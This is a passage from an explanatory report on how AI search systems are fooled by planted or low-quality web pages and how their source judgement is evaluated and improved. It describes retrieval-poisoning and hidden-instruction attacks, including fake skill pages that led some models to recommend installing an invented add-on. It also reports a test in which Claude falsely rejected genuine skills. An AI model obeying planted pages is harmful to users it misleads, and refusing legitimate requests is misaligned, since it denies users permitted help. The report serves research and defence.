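| NPR, July 2026 | 15 foreign state narratives | Not separated here | About 75% debunked, the rest failed or muddled |

The differences between rows of the table may not mean that chatbots got better or worse over time, because the tests used largely different claims. Some of the Pravda stories were almost three years old, while none of NPR's claims was more than about eight months old. The number of chatbots also varied, with four in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, six in NPR's and ten in NewsGuard's 2025 audits.

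The definition of failure also changed. NPR scored an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It called an answer that did only some of this "muddled". When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Another test might have counted this answer as repeating the claim, or as a cautious answer.

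Chance also affects the results. Alyukov and colleagues found that answers from separate sessions with Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed about 17% of the time on average. Six chatbots answering 30 questions each give 180 answers. If those answers were independent, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or about 15 points for a single chatbot's 30 answers. The true margins are wider because the questions come in pairs about the same story.

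Comparisons within the NPR test are more useful, because NPR asked every product the same questions. It checked how often each one failed to challenge the false story at all. Ordinary search results failed when every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on a small number of answers.

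The test still favoured the AI tools in one respect, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every narrative. A false claim that no fact-checker has noticed would be harder for them to handle. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Both the NPR test and the one by Alyukov and colleagues used only English. NPR also reports research in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese, apparently because the state controls so much of what people publish in that language.

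### One false page among real ones

Audits of live products measure both parts of the formula together, so a low failure rate could mean that the model is careful or that the search never found a false page. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the second part, the model's response, by always including one false or harmful page. It gave models five genuine search results, with the text of each page, and added that page at the end of the list. If the model searched again, the later results were all genuine.

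The test has 300 cases, 60 each for misinformation, biased content, advertising, harmful content and hidden instructions to the model. Dong and colleagues used it on 17 models, nine commercial and eight open. An attack counted as successful if the final answer did the harm the page was written to cause.

Failure rates depended heavily on how the system searched. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of cases when it received one set of results for the user's exact question. Its failure rate fell to 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and to 57.4% in a research system that divided the question into parts and reviewed what it had found. Models that reason before answering generally did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 4.6% of cases when running its own searches. Overall, misinformation succeeded more often than any other kind of attack, including hidden instructions.

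These models all had the same false page, so the supply of pages can't explain why some failed much more often than others. This is strong evidence that credulity matters. SearchGEO's tests with false product pages also found wide differences between models. The difference between one search and several may also help explain why summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR's test, though NPR did not examine the cause.

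Extra searches helped GPT-4.1-mini only when Dong and colleagues forced it to use them. When allowed up to nine searches, it failed in 74.3% of cases, about the same as with a limit of three. When forced to use all its searches, it failed in 49.9% of cases with three and 36.7% with nine. This is limited support for lateral reading, because the false page appeared only in the first search and the extra searches also diluted it with genuine pages. Someone who planted several pages could make the later searches unreliable too.

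Dong and colleagues built the test only from cases in which the false page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also assumed that the page would appear in the search results, though getting it there is the hardest part for most people who plant one. The failure rates therefore don't estimate how often AI search fails.

They did make a separate count of bad pages in ordinary searches. Of 8,933 highly ranked results, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites, with shallow text, heavy advertising or no sources that anyone could check. If these pages were spread evenly, a set of five results would include at least one of them about 20% of the time:

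1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵ ≈ 0.20

The real figure is probably lower, because bad pages tend to cluster around certain subjects. Most of them are also low-quality pages rather than planted falsehoods, but they can still affect answers. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 health questions with and without search, its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

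Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 because of a single scam page on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. ChatGPT had taken code from the page, and when the developer used it, the code exposed the private key to his funds.

GPT-4.1-mini could identify 44.2% of the false pages in the test when asked directly, but a general warning in its instructions hardly changed how it used them. Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. Models show a similar gap with satire, which they can explain on request but may still repeat. But GPT-4.1-mini also missed more than half of the false pages when looking for them, so part of the problem was that it couldn't recognise them.

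### How the companies responded

Companies have mostly corrected individual answers after somebody complained. DuckDuckGo told NPR that it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously". After NPR sent Microsoft questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google also updated some of its answers. These corrections help people who later ask the same questions, but do little to stop AI systems from using new planted pages.

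Google disputed NPR's method, arguing that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The second objection has some merit, and Alyukov and colleagues similarly think ordinary users seldom see Kremlin disinformation in chatbots' answers. But rarity is less reassuring when it comes to product recommendations, which people ask for all the time. A rare question can also matter a great deal to the person asking it, such as one about an unusual symptom.

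Google had reworded its spam rules two months before NPR's test. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them from the results. Google's *Latest documentation updates* says the change was meant to clarify that the rules cover all of Google Search. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change came on 15 May 2026 and extended existing rules without adding new ones. Since at least May 2025, search specialists had been complaining about companies that ranked themselves first.

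Google's rules fit some planted pages better than others. The Pravda network's automatic translation and republication look like what Google calls scraping and scaled content abuse. Germain's hot-dog page was original and appeared on his own site, so only the general ban on manipulation would apply. Enforcing that ban means judging the author's intent. The bixonimania preprints were on a genuine preprint server, and the rabies joke began on Reddit. Google has a rule against exploiting another site's reputation, but it exempts forums such as Reddit.

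Enforcement may also take years. PPC Land notes that Google began acting against artificial links on a large scale in 2012 and was still introducing new ways to detect them in 2022. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on how hard it is to stop this kind of manipulation at its source. The rules cover only Google Search, so other companies' chatbots need their own defences.

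Legal liability could give companies a stronger reason to act. Germain told Pierre-Louis that Section 230, an American law, protects technology companies from responsibility for what their users post but may not protect them from responsibility for statements generated by their own AI systems.

### Which checks would have caught the hoaxes

Someone who plants a page may only need a search program to find it, whereas a traditional forgery had to survive inspection by the people it was meant to fool. Several of these hoaxes would have failed the most basic historical checks.

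| Planted claim | Check that would have exposed it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | Read the whole document and look up the author's university | In the preprints, and in a search for the university |
| Hot-dog ranking | Ask what the author stood to gain and look for another report of the contest | On the page, and in the lack of other reports |
| Trump's death | Compare the story with other news | On any major news site, and in the cited ABC report |
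| *Le Point*'s supposed report | Look for it in the magazine | On the magazine's website |
| Pravda network stories | Trace the copying and find out who runs the sites | Partly on other sites, and partly in investigators' records |

A search agent could have found most of the evidence for the first four in a few minutes. Exposing the *Protocols* required a chance encounter with an obscure book, but exposing bixonimania did not. The main obstacle may have been that the chatbots received only part of each preprint.

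Three of the checks also depend on noticing that something is missing. Historians call this an argument from silence, and its strength depends on how likely other people would have been to mention the event. Suppose that if Trump had died, the chance of finding no report of it at any major news outlet two weeks later would be one in a million. If he were alive, finding no report would be almost certain. Finding none therefore divides the odds that he died by about a million. A contest between hot-dog-eating journalists might go unreported half the time, so finding no report of one only halves the odds that it happened. Germain's obvious interest in naming himself champion is a better reason to doubt that claim.

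An agent can treat a lack of results as evidence only if it has run a search that should have found something. The rabies answer suggests that Search Assist either did not run such a search or ignored the result. A person would probably have thought to check the news because the claim was so surprising.

The Pravda network is harder to deal with because its individual stories can look like ordinary news. A model could detect that a page matches a story in Russian state media, but working out that 150 sites belong to one network takes an investigation like those by NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project. This supports keeping a record of publishers outside the model, although such a record would not have helped with the preprint server, which also hosts genuine research.

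People noticed all of these hoaxes, but we can't infer much from them about how many others exist. Osmanovic Thunström and Germain revealed their own, and the members of r/poisonAI wanted an absurd answer that everyone would talk about. A company promoting a clinic has good reason to stay quiet and choose a believable claim. If it invents a modest success rate for the clinic's hair transplants, readers have no fictional university to look up, and the patient records that would disprove the claim are probably not on the web.

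## What do the evaluations measure?

Nobody can count the hoaxes that nobody has noticed, so researchers need deliberate tests to find out how well AI search systems judge their sources. The existing tests answer four different questions:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is it a good source for that claim?
4. Did the system use it because it had worked out where the page came from?

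A system can do well on the first three without doing the fourth. Suppose it answers a question about the minimum wage by citing an economist's paper because the paper came first in the search results. The citation is real and accurate, and the source is respectable, but the system would have cited minimumwage.com if that had come first.

Most evaluations stop at the second question, which a program can often answer by opening the link and comparing two texts. The third needs a standard for what makes a source good, and the fourth needs evidence of why the system used one page and not another.

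### Does the citation exist, and does it support the claim?

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

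When the tools couldn't find the article, they usually guessed instead of declining to answer. They invented some links, and others led to syndicated or copied versions. Paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than their free versions. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations.

The Tow Center's test was a simple exercise in external criticism, since the tool had to establish who published a text and when. A link to a copy can work and support the claim but still hide the text's origin, as ResFrac's copy of the *Onion* story did. The test could catch that mistake because the researchers knew the original. It did not cover whether the article was credible.

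Real pages can also disappear. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 1.3 million citations from ten models and found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's citations led to pages nobody could reach. One model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but readers could no longer check it because the government had shut down that address months earlier.

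Two studies answer the second question. The Washington University study found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. An earlier study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) found full support for only 51.5% of cited statements, according to Seo and colleagues.

A system could fix all of these serious failures and still rely on untrustworthy sources. The main claim in Google's advice to eat rocks would have passed both checks, because the ResFrac page existed and did contain that advice.

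### Is the source a good one?

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded the pages that AI systems cite instead of the answers they write. They put 100 questions to 12 systems: eight language models with search, three search tools designed for AI systems, and ordinary Google search. A model then marked 3,996 sources from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three of these concern the content (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality). The other five are freshness, a named author, clear ownership, the site's reputation and a readable layout. The overall score gives extra weight to content:

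score = 100 × (1.5 × sum of the three content marks + sum of the other five marks) / 47.5

A page with full marks on everything scores 100, and one with the lowest marks scores 20. The table shows the averages for six of the systems.

| System | Relevance (1–5) | Ownership (1–5) | Site's reputation (1–5) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.79 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.32 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
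| Gensee | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Google search | 3.95 | 3.88 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.04 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

The pages GPT-5 cited were no more relevant than Google's, but they came from sites with clearer ownership and better reputations. OpenAI's system evidently favours established sites. The model may have reasoned about who owned them or favoured familiar names, or the search engine may have ranked those sites higher. SourceBench can't distinguish these explanations because it counts only the pages cited in the final answer. If a system opened a front group's page, investigated the owner and rejected the page, the score wouldn't reflect that work.

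The marks for ownership also have a weakness that Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers would recognise, because the judging model, as Jin and colleagues describe it, works from the text of the page. It might give minimumwage.com a good mark for naming a research institute as its parent.

Two graduate students marked 45 pages by hand to set a standard for the judge. Jin and colleagues used these pages both to choose the judge's examples and to measure its errors, so its errors on new pages may be larger. The judge's freshness marks were off by 0.91 on average, while the 12 systems' average freshness marks differed by at most 0.7. Averaging over hundreds of pages reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

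One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. The researchers conclude that a good search tool can replace reasoning, because a DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 76.0 with Gensee and a reasoning version scored 75.8 with Tavily. That 0.2-point gap is far too small to support the conclusion. The reasoning version scored only 74.1 with Gensee.

*Verified Misguidance* combines the second and third questions. Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert help with subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They put them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, and could evaluate 761,495 of the citations. Each citation got three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

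- For purpose, 5.1% of citations failed, for example because an advertisement answered a factual question.
- For type of source, 27.1% failed. A personal blog may be fine for cooking but not for medicine.
- For fidelity, 30.6% failed because the sentence misrepresented the page or the page didn't contain the claim.

In all, 19.8% of citations failed only because the type of source was unsuitable, so an evaluation that checked only whether the source supported the claim would have passed them.

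The two larger problems tended to affect different models. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% did not faithfully represent the source. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. GPT-5 came first in SourceBench but was among the worst at representing its sources faithfully.

The type-of-source score comes from a table of ten subjects by six kinds of publication. Panels of specialists checked the table, but in effect it scores genre without accounting for the author, so a leading immunologist's blog gets the same score as a stranger's.

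The abstract's claim that up to 96% of users encounter a misleading citation is based on one Grok model, for which 96.1% of responses had at least one citation that failed on at least one score. Answers with many citations will usually look bad on this measure. If each of ten citations independently has a 13% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%.

Seo and colleagues also found that the company behind a model accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in the three failure rates. They think this points to the companies' search systems. If so, it would support the case for judging sources outside the model. But models from the same company also share training methods. With only ten models from five companies, the company would account for about 44% of the variation even if the rates were random.

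### Does the system know what to check?

Two evaluations address the fourth question more closely because they focus on what a reader should find out about a news story. Both are part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which sets shared tasks for search researchers and has people assess the results.

The first evaluation took its name and idea from lateral reading. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes how systems wrote ten questions about each of 50 news articles. Human assessors graded each question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). The best entry averaged 2.8. GPT-4 averaged 1.9 when given the instructions written for the human assessors, and 2.1 when also given an example.

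Systems were quite good at finding documents that answered a given question. Writing the right questions was harder, and the models' questions overlapped little with those the assessors wrote.

In the second year, the organisers renamed the track DRAGUN and had assessors first research 30 articles, sometimes for several hours, then list each article's important questions and the expected answers. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke give the example of an opinion piece in *The Spectator* by Steve Milloy, who argued that the media had wrongly blamed climate change for Canadian wildfires. According to the sample list, a reader needs to know that Milloy has "close and long-standing financial ties to oil companies". The list also includes a check of his claim that wildfires in Canada have been declining. There are fewer fires, but they burn a larger area.

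These are the historian's questions about authorship, motive and agreement with other evidence. Systems had to write their own ten questions and a 250-word report for the reader. An essential question was worth 4 points, a useful one 2 and a background one 1:

report score = sum of (points × share of the expected answers covered) / sum of points

Suppose a list has one question of each kind. A report that covers half the expected answers to the essential question and all of those to the useful one scores (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 7, or 0.57.

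The best report entry averaged only 0.23, partly because reports were short and had to cite a fixed collection of pages, while the assessors had used the live web. Those limits don't explain the results for questions, where the best entry, Perplexity's Deep Research, scored 0.354 and ChatGPT's equivalent scored 0.231. The reports mostly failed by leaving out what the assessors considered important, and rarely contradicted the assessors' answers.

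*From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes an entry that added trust scores for websites. The entry's reports averaged 0.078, but it relied on a small model, so the low average is little evidence about whether trust scores help.

DRAGUN, which ended after 2025, comes closest of these evaluations to testing source criticism, but its task explicitly required systems to assess an article's trustworthiness. People using a search system ask about topics such as wildfires rather than about authors such as Steve Milloy. As with satire, a system that can examine an author's motives on request may not do so when answering an ordinary question.

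Researchers need a record of a system's searches to see whether it investigates sources without being told to. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors in such records. One category is relying on search snippets without opening the page, and another is overlooking contradictions or relying too heavily on one source. These errors are useful signs of poor source criticism, but they don't show whether an agent worked out who was behind a page.

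*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. No published benchmark seems to follow a claim from the answer to the cited page, then to the page's maker, and then to the system's reason for trusting it.

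### Other explanations for a good score

A model may have learned the answer to a question during training. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. Scoring only the answers would not have shown this difference in sources.

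Even a test with carefully chosen sources can fail to measure how well agents judge theirs. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 research tasks with 6,400 separate answers. It records the quality of every source behind the answer key on four levels, from official filings to informal posts. But it marks agents on their answers and calculations, so an agent could get credit for a correct figure found on a bad site.

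Researchers can first ask each question without search to see whether the model can already answer it, or they can use recent or invented facts. But models may be less likely to accept claims about invented products because the names are unfamiliar.

Most of these tests also use a model to grade the answers, sometimes one of the models being tested. GPT-5.5 graded DEEPWEB-BENCH and had the top score, 33.4%. In the SearchGEO test of fake product recommendations, GPT-5.4-mini drafted the false pages, graded the answers and finished second. Chen and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the results. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every grade in a sample, and the main patterns held when Claude rewrote the false pages.

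Simple agreement with human graders can be misleading. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, built an automatic judge for DRAGUN that matched people's labels for the reports 86.7% of the time. But about 86% of the human labels were "none", meaning that the report didn't address the expected answer. A judge that always chose "none" would have done almost as well. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

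kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The DRAGUN judge had a kappa of 0.50 but ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order as people did, so it is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether one report mentioned one fact. In the 2024 track, a small Llama model that judged whether documents were useful had a kappa of only 0.133, and it accepted many documents that people considered useless. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* had a much higher kappa, between 0.79 and 0.88.

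A model could also recognise the test itself. Before running SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues had people review 264 files of generated material and remove telltale patterns that recurred across files, along with passages in which a false page cast doubt on its own claim. Without this step, a model could have scored well by spotting the patterns and ignoring where the pages came from. A useful check would be to train a simple program to separate planted pages from genuine ones by wording alone. If it succeeds, the test is probably too easy to recognise.

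Attack success rates can miss smaller effects. Chen and colleagues also measured how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the chained-citation attacks that failed, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3 compared with a run without false pages. The model didn't recommend the invented product in these cases, but the false pages may have influenced its answer.

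### When refusal looks like good judgement

Suppose a test contains 100 planted pages and a system rejects them all. Its attack success rate is 0%, which looks perfect. If it also rejects 100 sound pages, its false rejection rate is 100%, and it has shown no ability to tell the two apart. A simple combined measure makes this visible:

discrimination = 100% − attack success rate − false rejection rate

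| System | Attack success | False rejection | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every page | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts every page | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects 70% of pages at random | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Judges the pages, with some mistakes | 10% | 15% | 75% |

The first three systems ignore the page's content, and all score zero. A test with only planted pages would rank the first system above the fourth.

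Chen and colleagues looked for false rejection in a small additional experiment using OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant with add-ons called skills. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for ten high-stakes tasks, first with genuine search results and then with three false pages promoting an invented skill.

When given genuine results, Claude denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was real or safe in eight of the ten cases, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When given the false pages, Claude always rejected the invented skill, while GPT-5.4-mini always recommended it and gave the exact command to install it. By the measure above, discrimination was 20% for Claude and 0% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures are rough, because the false rejections often concerned OpenClaw itself, while the attacks promoted a particular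 skill.

The researchers then tested false pages about add-ons, called skills, for three assistants in 18 cases. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly all of SearchGEO's main attacks. One possible reason for the difference is that it could recommend established password managers and banks in the main tests but had no familiar skills to recommend in this one.

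Claude's caution seems to have depended on both the risk and the product, so its 80% is not a general rate of false rejection either. In four of the scenarios, the researchers changed the task so that the skill would only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude's false rejections fell from 80% to zero, although it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases. It also made no false rejections in three questions about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools.

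That caution has some value, because a malicious add-on with access to a company's payroll could do far more damage than an unhelpful answer. How to weigh the two errors depends on the use, but a test has to report both. DEEPWEB-BENCH partly addresses this by giving full marks for a justified "not available" only where no authoritative source discloses the figure.

### A direct test of reasoning about origin

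Several experiments have changed one detail of a text and kept the rest the same. For example, Khan and colleagues swapped the names of news outlets, and Fang and colleagues added invented dates. These experiments show that models respond to labels, but not whether a model can work out where a page comes from when the page itself is unhelpful or misleading, as the fact-checkers did with minimumwage.com.

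To test whether a system reasons about a source's origin, the deciding evidence has to be somewhere other than the source's name or address. Suppose a user asks whether tap water in a flooded town is safe to drink. Two unfamiliar websites with equally respectable names carry the same report that it is unsafe. An official register, which the system can find with a second search, shows that a public laboratory runs one site and a bottled-water company runs the other. In a second version of the test, the researchers swap the two register entries and change nothing else. A system that reasons about origin should now trust the other site more. If it prefers the same site in both versions, it is responding to the name or the address.

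The same method works for genre and date. Each row of the table describes a matched pair of pages.

| What differs | Where the evidence is | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: a public laboratory or a bottled-water seller | Official register | Rely on the laboratory; look for other evidence before relying on the seller |
| Genre: a news report or a humour column | The publisher's description of the section | Use the report; keep the joke out of the facts |
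| Date: samples from this week or from a flood three years ago, with the same posting date | The laboratory's log of samples | Use the new result; search for a newer one to replace the old |
| Nothing relevant: a different typeface or sidebar | None needed | Use both pages in the same way |

The last row identifies systems that react to any change at all. The user's question shouldn't mention reliability, because the test measures what the system does unprompted.

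A system should get credit only if it responds correctly to both pages in a pair. In each of the first three rows, the system should use one page and not the other, so accepting every page or rejecting every page gets no pairs right. Tossing a coin for each page would get about a quarter of the pairs right, or 50 out of 200, give or take about 12.

The facts would have to be new or invented so that the model couldn't already know them, and the site names would have to be equally unfamiliar in every version. Human fact-checkers should try the test first, with the same search tool and time limit, to confirm that the evidence can be found. If the permitted answers are "safe", "unsafe" and "not established", a simple program can mark them without a model acting as judge.

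The researchers should also save every search and every page the system opens, so they can tell whether it failed by never looking for the owner or by relying on the bottled-water company even after opening the register.

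## Does supplying reliability from outside the model work?

Developers can rank pages partly by information about their publishers, write a profile of each publisher, or limit the search to documents that experts have approved. They can also keep the same sources and tell the model to examine them more carefully. All of these remedies leave the model itself unchanged, unlike the training that Schuster and colleagues used against repetition.

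### Ranking pages by type of source

The simplest remedy multiplies a page's relevance by a number for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this formula:

score = similarity × prior

The prior is a fixed estimate of how reliable each type of source is. Peer-reviewed papers got 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, users' posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

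Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and a government page has 0.70. An ordinary search puts the blog first. With the priors, the blog scores 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.41 and the government page 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, so the government page comes first. The extra step requires almost no computation.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried this on 120 health documents. They had written ten of these to mislead and labelled them as AI-generated or posted by users. Over ten questions, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. The prior contains no information about a document's subject, so the gain probably came from the makeup of the collection. Most of the relevant documents may have been of types that the prior rates highly.

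The effect on the misleading documents was much smaller. They filled 16 of the 50 places in the top-five results without the priors and 14 with them. For two questions they became more common, apparently because the formula pushed down harmless documents that also had low priors.

A fixed prior does badly when a usually reliable source makes a mistake. A blog can't score above 0.50 even if it matches the question perfectly, so it ranks below any government page with a similarity above 0.56. If the government page gives an outdated figure and an expert's blog corrects it, the outdated figure still ranks higher.

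A forger can also imitate a trusted type of source. If the system labels the blog post in the example as a government page, the post's score rises to 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.74. The post again outranks the real government page, and it now has a large advantage over honest blogs. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents with false labels were harder to keep out of the results.

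An optional step in their system could make imitation easier. It raises a document's prior according to the priors of the three documents most similar to it:

new prior = old prior + 0.1 × sum of (similarity × neighbour's prior)

An AI-generated page starts with a prior of 0.30. If it has a similarity of 0.80 to each of three government pages, its prior rises by 0.1 × 3 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.22, to 0.52. Its resemblance to official pages therefore puts it slightly above the starting prior of an ordinary blog. This adjustment made little difference in this small collection.

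### Estimating reliability from agreement

Priors for types of source ignore the record of each publisher. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate that record without human fact-checkers, by measuring how often a source agrees with others:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Have a model answer a set of test questions from each source separately, with "I don't know" as an option.
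3. For each question, treat the answer with the most total weight as correct.
4. Score each source by the share of its answers that match.
5. Turn the scores into new weights, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

The weight of a source is

weight = number of sources × score − 1

One question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave the correct answer, November 2017, and three gave no answer. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018. But the two sources that gave 2018 had scores of 0.26 and 0.32, and therefore a combined weight of 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92). The source that gave 2017 had a score of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the correct answer won.

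In simulated collections, this method beat both a majority vote and ordinary RAG. Its main drawback is that the model must read each source separately. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o mini had to process about 627,000 tokens, or small pieces of text, for each question. Consulting only the four most reliable sources that had relevant information cut this to about 5,400 tokens and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

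Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, and the true shares of accurate claims were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. These are good results, but the news search may have returned fact-checks of the same claims. The researchers expect specialised subjects to be harder because there is less to compare a claim with.

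Agreement between sources is evidence of reliability only when the sources are independent, so copied sources undermine the method. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, notes that Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava identified this problem in 2009.

Suppose two of five sources are careful sites that are right 90% of the time and never make the same mistake. The third is right only half the time, and the other two copy it. These three matching sites outvote the careful ones on every question, so the method treats their answers as correct. A careful site agrees with them only when both are right, which happens on 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of questions.

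| Source | True reliability | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each careful site | 90% | 45% | 1.25 |
| The unreliable site and each of its copies | 50% | 100% | 4.00 |

Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the copies now have a total weight of 12 against 2.5. Hwang and colleagues did not include copied sources in their main experiments. A developer could remove detectable copies first, but would probably miss coordinated pages with different wording.

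### Written profiles of publishers

A score doesn't show why a source is unreliable, or on which subjects. Michael Schlichtkrull, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, proposed giving models and readers a short written profile instead, which he calls a media background check. It covers things such as who owns an outlet, how it makes money, its known biases and any failed fact-checks. He describes the work as source criticism. He proposed the checks partly because, in an early trial, a popular chatbot denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

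Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 profiles from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, and tested whether models could write similar ones. He then asked 11 researchers in fields such as automated fact-checking to answer questions using two web pages that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), at 2.88 without the profiles and 1.95 with them. The experiment did not measure whether they chose the better page.

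In a second experiment, GPT-4 answered questions from a single web page, with and without a profile of the page's publisher. In 220 comparisons, the researchers preferred the answer written with the profile 165 times and the one without it 26 times. They also found the answers with profiles much less misleading. They were more evenly divided on which answer gave a better understanding of the subject, at 69 to 56 with 95 ties. Schlichtkrull reports this difference as significant, but it could easily arise by chance.

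GPT-3.5 wrote the profiles in both experiments with the help of Google searches, so even imperfect profiles can be useful. But model-written profiles are far from complete. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, which lets researchers test models without paying for live searches whose results keep changing. Eight models wrote profiles with and without these documents, and none reproduced as much as 30% of the facts in the human-written versions. The best, GPT-4o mini, reproduced 28.3% from memory and 29.9% with the documents.

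The measure is noisy, since human-written profiles scored only 84% when Schlichtkrull compared them with themselves. But the profiles also did poorly when Nichols and colleagues read a sample of them. For 71% of the 34 local news outlets in the sample, the profile scored no more than 1 out of 3 for useful information. A model's profile of *The Jackson Sun*, for example, stated that there was no public record of the paper failing a fact-check, which would be reassuring only if fact-checkers regularly examined the paper.

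Updating a profile can introduce contradictions. The researchers told the models to add new information without deleting anything, so one profile of a Boston television station first reported no notable failed fact-checks and later cited the station as an example of distorting facts.

Schlichtkrull also acknowledges a problem that no profile can fully solve, which is that its information comes from other sources that may themselves need a background check. A public relations firm that can create a research institute can also create flattering pages about it.

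### An approved collection or the open web

Einarsson and colleagues measured what a system gains and loses by using only approved documents. They had Evrópuvefur, the Icelandic service on the European Union, answer 287 questions twice, once from its own archive and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

| Result | Archive | Open web |
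|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, counting only answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer objected to | 6% | 35% |

The model answered far more questions using the web, but its answers from the archive were better when the archive covered the subject. When the archive didn't have enough material, the model usually reported that. More archive answers were publishable than answered the question, so the reviewers must have been willing to publish some that only reported a lack of material.

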